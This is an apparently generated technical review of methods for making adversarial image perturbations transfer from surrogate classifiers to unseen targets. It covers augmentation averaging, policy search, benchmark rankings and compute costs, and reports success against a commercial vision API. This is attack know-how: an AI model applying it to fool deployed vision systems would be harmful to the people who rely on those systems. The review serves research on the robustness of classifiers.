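A surrogate's gradients can also be consistent under noise without being invariant to resizing. For adversarially trained surrogates, the average cosine under faint noise is at least 0.98, so their gradients barely change, yet DI makes most of their attacks transfer worse. DI would have no effect if these surrogates were invariant to resizing and padding, so resizing the image evidently still changes their gradients.

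## Training augmentations used inside the attack

Diverse inputs and the translation-invariant attack resize and shift the image, but developers can use dozens of other augmentations when training classifiers. Yun and colleagues collected 46 of these from a survey and two software libraries and applied them while crafting perturbations. They used public checkpoints as surrogates and did not retrain them, so their results cover only augmentation in the attack.

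### Averaging over altered copies

The attack is MI-FGSM with a different gradient. At each of ten steps, it does the following:

1. Make a set of $m$ images from the current adversarial image. One is the unaltered image and the rest are augmented copies.
2. Compute the gradient of the surrogate's loss on each, with respect to the pixels of the unaltered image.
3. Average these gradients with equal weights:
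$$\bar g = \frac{1}{m}\left[\nabla_x J(x^*_t, y) + \sum_{k=1}^{m-1} \nabla_x J(A_k(x^*_t), y)\right],$$
where $A_k$ produces the $k$-th augmented copy.
4. Add the average to the momentum sum and take the usual sign step.

The attack therefore computes $10m$ gradients per image, compared with 10 for plain MI-FGSM.

An attacker can apply augmentations in series, each to the output of the one before, or in parallel, all to the same image. If each operation makes five copies of every image it receives, three operations make 125 copies in series and 15 in parallel. Adversarial examples also transferred better with parallel augmentation, succeeding 88.9% of the time on average, compared with 26.1% in series, with the same augmentations and an Inception v3 surrogate. Yun and colleagues suspect that applying the augmentations in series damaged the images too much, because the surrogate classified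 only 21.0% of those copies correctly, compared with 82.4% of the parallel ones.

They made one exception. Following earlier attacks, they kept diverse inputs, brightness scaling and the translation-invariant blur in series, a combination they call DST.

### Seven categories and two searches

| Category | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 14 | greyscale, colour jitter, swapping colour channels |
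| Deletion | 4 | Cutout, random erasing, random crop |
| Filters | 13 | sharpening, blurring, edge detection |
| Mixing images | 1 | CutMix |
| Style | 6 | fog, rain, repainting in the style of a Picasso self-portrait |
| Automated policy | 1 | AutoAugment |
| Spatial | 7 | rotation, perspective, flips |

The paper's text mentions twelve colour operations, but its lists contain fourteen, the number needed for the total of 46. AutoAugment is the only automated policy in the study, which did not include RandAugment.

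The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 18 networks, four of them adversarially trained. The perturbation budget on ImageNet was 16/255 unless otherwise noted. Success rates include every perturbed image that the target misclassified.

Yun and colleagues first searched for good combinations by testing all 128 subsets of seven augmentations: greyscale, Cutout, sharpening, the Picasso style, AutoAugment, DST and Admix. Admix is an earlier attack that adds a faint copy of an image from another class and keeps the original label. Adding an augmentation nearly always raised the success rate or left it unchanged, though sharpening and the Picasso style sometimes lowered it. The best subset contained everything except the Picasso style.

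Testing every subset of the 46 augmentations plus DST and Admix would take about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ trials, so a genetic search replaced the exhaustive one. It started with 20 random combinations, in which each augmentation had a 55% chance of appearing. More successful combinations were more likely to become parents. Each child kept what its two parents shared, and a coin flip determined whether it kept each augmentation found in only one of them. Each augmentation then had a 10% chance of being added or removed. After two generations, the search selected a combination of 33 augmentations.

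That list of 33 is a poor guide to which augmentations work. The search tried a few dozen combinations at most, and an average starting combination already contained 26 of the 48 candidates. The list also omits greyscale, which helped most when augmentations were added one at a time in a separate test, and includes CutMix, which hurt most in that test.

Both searches also scored combinations on the ImageNet models that later served as targets, which an attacker without access to the target could not do. On ordinary ImageNet targets, the combination of 33 beat the best earlier attack by 7.6 points (92.6% compared with 85.0%). On Google Cloud Vision, which was not used in the search, the margin was only 0.8 points (82.1% compared with 81.3%), and the smaller combination from the exhaustive search did worse than the earlier attack. In the cloud test, each image was crafted on four surrogates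 at once, which may also have narrowed the margin.

### Which augmentations helped

Yun and colleagues added ten augmentations to DST one at a time. These are the average success rates from an Inception v3 surrogate to the eleven other ImageNet models:

| Added to DST | Success (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.8 | |
| Greyscale | 87.0 | +5.2 |
| Colour jitter | 85.9 | +4.1 |
| Random erasing | 84.9 | +3.1 |
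| Swapping colour channels | 84.8 | +3.0 |
| Cutout | 84.1 | +2.3 |
| Colour shift along principal components | 83.5 | +1.7 |
| AutoAugment | 82.9 | +1.1 |
| Sharpening | 80.1 | −1.7 |
| Picasso style | 73.5 | −8.3 |
| CutMix | 54.0 | −27.8 |

Without DST, none of the ten was competitive with earlier attacks. Adding greyscale raises the number of gradients per step from five to ten, but the extra averaging probably doesn't explain the gain, since the earlier attacks barely improved when given more copies.

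The chain rule suggests what greyscale does. It replaces a pixel's three colour values with one weighted sum, using weights of 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114. If the surrogate's gradient at the grey pixel is $(a, b, c)$, the gradient for the original colours is

$$(0.299,\; 0.587,\; 0.114)\times(a+b+c).$$

All three entries have the same sign. For example, $(2, -1, 0.5)$ becomes about $(0.45, 0.88, 0.17)$. Greyscale copies therefore push a pixel lighter or darker, rather than raising one colour and lowering another. Surrogate and target may agree more about patterns of light and dark than about colour, though the study doesn't test this. The formula does fit the study's finding that the exact weights hardly matter as long as each is above 0.1.

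The study includes random cropping, rotation, flips and perspective changes only in the combination of 33, so it gives no separate figure for any of them. None of the ten single additions is a spatial change.

The combinations did better than any single addition. Averaged over all surrogates, the success rates were:

| Attack | Ordinary targets (%) | Adversarially trained targets (%) | Gradients per step |
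|---|---|---|---|
| DST | 82.1 | 77.4 | 5 |
| DST with greyscale | 86.2 | 83.1 | 10 |
| Best of the exhaustive search | 89.6 | 85.3 | 30 |
| Combination of 33 | 92.6 | 91.8 | 165 |

At a budget of 8/255, the advantage on ordinary targets is less clear. An earlier attack combines noise and dropped patches with diverse inputs and the translation-invariant blur, and takes 100 steps with one gradient each. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, it beat the combination of 33 on five of seven ordinary targets while using about a sixteenth as many gradients. It did much worse on the vision transformer (32.3% compared with 52.6%) and on all the adversarially trained targets.

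### Usefulness in training is a poor guide

The best-known training methods rank low when used in the attack. AutoAugment, which raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.3 points, adds less to the attack than swapping colour channels does, and CutMix, a standard part of modern training recipes, is the worst of the ten augmentations Yun and colleagues compared. They didn't measure how much each augmentation improves accuracy when used in training, so their ranking can't be compared item by item with a ranking for training.

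CutMix may fail because it replaces part of the image with part of another photograph while the attack, unlike training, leaves the label unchanged. The surrogate's loss on that label may then be high because of the pasted object, and its gradient may be of little use for disguising the original one. Losing part of the object isn't enough to explain the 28-point drop, since Cutout blanked up to 40% of the image and still helped slightly.

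### Does augmentation smooth the gradient?

Yun and colleagues argue that averaging over augmented copies makes the gradient change less from step to step, so the attack is less likely to follow peculiarities of the surrogate. They prove this for random noise. Let $s$ be the noise's standard deviation, $z$ a vector of independent standard normal values, and $I$ an upper bound on the length of the surrogate's gradient. The averaged gradient is

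$$\bar g(x) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\nabla J(x + s z)\right].$$

Its rate of change in the direction of a unit vector $u$ is

$$D_u\,\bar g(x) = \frac{1}{s}\,\mathbb{E}_z\left[(u\cdot z)\,\nabla J(x+sz)\right].$$

Since the gradient is never longer than $I$ and the average of $|u \cdot z|$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$,

$$\|D_u\,\bar g(x)\|_2 \le \frac{I}{s}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx \frac{0.8\,I}{s}.$$

Doubling the noise halves the bound. The paper's bound divides by $s^2$ because of an error in the final integral, but its conclusion that more noise gives a smoother gradient still holds.

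The bound limits how quickly the averaged gradient changes direction, but it doesn't establish whether that gradient points in a direction that also fools the target. With enough noise, the average could be very smooth and nearly useless. The proof also covers only noise added to the pixels. Greyscale is a fixed conversion with no randomness to average over, and Yun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't confirm the theorem's conditions for all their augmentations.

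They therefore measured the cosine similarity between gradients at consecutive steps of the attack. Across attacks from an Inception v3 surrogate, transfer tended to rise with this similarity, and both of their combinations had smoother gradients than most other attacks. But the combinations average 30 and 165 copies, and averaging more copies can itself make consecutive gradients more similar.

The combination of 33 is better compared with an attack that adds Gaussian noise to DST, because both average over 165 copies. The noise attack had the smoothest gradients of all but transferred less well than the combination of 33, and even slightly less well than the 30-copy combination. Smoothness may help transfer, but the kind of augmentation also matters.

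### Searching for a policy for targeted attacks

In *AutoAugment Input Transformation for Highly Transferable Targeted Attacks*, Lu, Liu and He (2023) adapt automated policies to attacks that aim for a particular wrong label. They had noticed that combinations of transformations with higher targeted success also gave the target label a higher score on the surrogate, so their method, AAIT, searches for a policy that raises this score.

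The policy has ten sub-policies of two operations each, with a probability and a magnitude for every operation. AutoAugment trains a classifier to score each proposal, whereas AAIT adjusts the probabilities and magnitudes by gradient descent on a fixed surrogate:

1. Draw a batch of clean images with their target labels and split it into halves $A$ and $B$.
2. Transform $A$ with a randomly chosen sub-policy to get $A'$.
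3. Estimate the distance $d(A', B)$ between the two sets of images. It grows when the transformed images stop looking natural.
4. Compute the surrogate's loss $\ell$ for the target labels.
5. Change the policy to reduce
$$d(A', B) + \eta\,\ell, \qquad \eta = 0.3.$$

AAIT's search needs no access to any target model, unlike the two searches by Yun and colleagues. During the attack, AAIT averages the gradients from five transformed images at each of 300 steps, for a total of 1,500 gradients.

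The policy uses only shears, shifts, rotations and flips. Lu and colleagues chose these after a trial with a ResNet-50 surrogate, in which they added policies to diverse inputs, the translation-invariant blur and momentum. These are the targeted success rates, in percent:

| Added policy | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6 | 62.2 | 9.7 |
| Spatial operations | 91.5 | 86.6 | 59.5 |
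| Colour operations | 67.2 | 56.0 | 15.0 |

They conclude that colour operations reduce transfer, although these operations helped against Inception v3. Colour jitter and greyscale also helped the untargeted attacks of Yun and colleagues, so whether a colour operation helps may depend on the attack's goal, the surrogate or how the attack applies it.

In the main ImageNet experiment, with a budget of 16/255, the next best method was ODI, which renders the adversarial image onto 3D objects before computing the gradient. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, AAIT averaged 64.1% across ten convolutional networks and ODI averaged 57.7%. With Inception v3, the averages were 36.1% and 30.5%. These averages include the surrogate itself, and excluding it gives AAIT a lead of 7.0 points from DenseNet-121 and 5.9 from Inception v3. Transformers remained hard to fool. From DenseNet-121, AAIT averaged 20.3%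 against them and ODI averaged 15.5%.

Lu and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen shears and rotations, so these results don't show whether the search was worthwhile. Such a comparison would be especially useful because RandAugment matched AutoAugment's ImageNet accuracy on ResNet-50 without a separate policy search.

### Where attack-time transformations stand

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues compares 19 attack-time transformations, all with a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16/255. It doesn't include AAIT or the combinations found by Yun and colleagues.

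The leading method is OPS, from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo, Liu and colleagues). It adds random noise to the image, applies a random chain of one to four operations, and averages the gradients over many such draws. The second-best method, L2T, from *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024), learns which operations to combine at each step of the attack.

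| Attack | Average success (%) | Success on ViT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, no transformation | 38.3 | 14.5 |
| Translation-invariant attack | 38.8 | 15.3 |
| Brightness scaling | 47.9 | 24.5 |
| Diverse inputs | 49.6 | 27.5 |
| Admix | 56.6 | 32.5 |
| Shuffling and rotating blocks | 74.0 | 54.3 |
| L2T | 76.4 | 63.2 |
| OPS | 91.2 | 90.6 |

The averages cover the surrogate, seven other ordinary networks and five defences, but the effect of the translation-invariant attack varies widely between these targets. It raises success against a defence that purifies images with a diffusion model from 13.3% to 32.3%, but lowers it against the Swin transformer from 28.1% to 19.0%.

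The ranking changes for targeted attacks. L2T leads with 56.6%, ahead of Everywhere with 41.3% and OPS with 37.7%. Everywhere is an attack that feeds the surrogate many small copies of the image's regions. In their text, Wang and colleagues call Everywhere the best method, but L2T scores higher in their results.

The benchmark gives every untargeted attack ten steps but doesn't equalize the number of gradients per step. Diverse inputs needs one. OPS computes $T(N_p N_e + 1)$ gradients over $T$ steps, where $N_e$ is the number of noise samples and $N_p$ the number of operation chains for each. Guo and colleagues report how this affects transfer from ResNet-18 to ViT:

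| $N_p$ and $N_e$ | Gradients per image | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 260 | 58.7 |
| 10 | 1,010 | 71.2 |
| 30 | 9,010 | 76.3 |

The last five points took about 8,000 extra gradients per image. With very few gradients, diverse inputs did better than OPS. Guo and colleagues say this is because most of their operations are less effective than diverse inputs, and a small random sample often leaves diverse inputs out.

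### Augmenting the model itself

Guo and colleagues describe OPS as augmenting the surrogate. They treat the surrogate $f$ as one point in a space of possible classifiers, where composing it with an operation gives a neighbouring classifier, $f'(x) = f(\mathrm{op}(x+\delta))$. The attacker tries to fool many neighbours, hoping that the target resembles them.

Computing $f'$ is the same as transforming the image and passing it to $f$, so OPS is still an attack-time transformation. The distance used to define neighbours is also weak because it is only the difference between two classifiers' average losses. Two networks with equal average losses have a distance of zero even if their gradients are unrelated.

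An attack can change the network more directly by adding random noise to the surrogate's intermediate features while computing the gradient, as Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024) do in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation*. In the 2026 benchmark, this raises MI-FGSM's average from 38.3% to 49.2%, almost the same as with diverse inputs, and it also needs no extra gradients.

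### The same operation in two places

Let $P$ be the augmentation policy used in training and $Q$ the set of transformations used in the attack. Training fits the weights $\theta$ once:

$$\theta_P = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{T\sim P}\left[L_\theta(Tx, y)\right].$$

The attack holds those weights fixed and estimates a new gradient at every step:

$$\bar g_t = \mathbb{E}_{T\sim Q}\left[\nabla_x L_{\theta_P}(Tx^*_t, y)\right].$$

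Changing $P$ alters what the surrogate responds to for every later image and attack, while changing $Q$ affects only how the attacker combines an existing surrogate's gradients.

The same kind of operation can raise transfer when used in the attack and lower it when used in surrogate training. Cutout in the attack raised transfer by 2.3 points on ImageNet, while strong Cutout in training lowered it by 16 points on CIFAR-10. Admix reduces to brightness scaling when the second image has zero weight, so the benchmark's rise from 47.9% with scaling alone to 56.6% with Admix partly measures what mixing adds, although Admix usually also averages more copies. But Mixup in training sharply reduced transfer. These experiments used different datasets and surrogates, so only the direction of the effects is comparable.

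CutMix harmed transfer in both places, but DSM is an exception in the benchmark. It trains a new surrogate on CutMix images with help from a pretrained teacher network, and reaches an average of 58.3% with plain MI-FGSM. The teacher may compensate for the harm CutMix does, or the harm may come from the usual mixed labels rather than the images, but the benchmark results don't show which.

None of these studies varied the same augmentation in both surrogate training and the attack. Yun and colleagues kept the training fixed, and the benchmark leaves out combinations of attacks from different categories. *SoK* (2023), a survey of black-box attacks, also lists input augmentation and changes to surrogate training as separate families.

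A suitable experiment would need two surrogates, one trained with an augmentation policy and one without, and would attack from each with and without the same operations. Write $r_{ij}$ for the transfer success rate, where $i$ is 1 if training used the policy and $j$ is 1 if the attack did. The quantity of interest is

$$(r_{11} - r_{10}) - (r_{01} - r_{00}).$$

A negative value would mean that the attack-time operations help less once the surrogate has trained on them, as the invariance argument predicts.

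Training augmentation could also make attack-time augmentation more useful. In experiments by Yun and colleagues, long series of augmentations failed when the surrogate could no longer recognize the images. A surrogate trained on heavily augmented images should recognize more of them, so an attacker might be able to use stronger transformations.

### What each costs

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so a 90-epoch run processes about 115 million images, each with a forward and a backward pass. An attack gradient also takes a forward and a backward pass, but it uses somewhat less compute because it skips the gradients for the weights.

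By this rough count, an attacker could run the combination of 33, with 1,650 gradients per image, on about 70,000 images using the compute of one training run. With DST and greyscale, at 100 gradients per image, the attacker could process over a million. Retraining is therefore an inefficient way to attack a few thousand images, but the compute it needs doesn't grow with their number, and downloading a checkpoint takes almost none.

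Some augmentations are slow to compute, so an attack's running time depends on more than the number of gradients. On one graphics card, Yun and colleagues needed 1.1 seconds per image for DST with greyscale and 40.3 seconds for the combination of 33 augmentations. Sampling 30 of the combination's 165 copies at each step cut the time to 5.5 seconds, with roughly the same transfer success.
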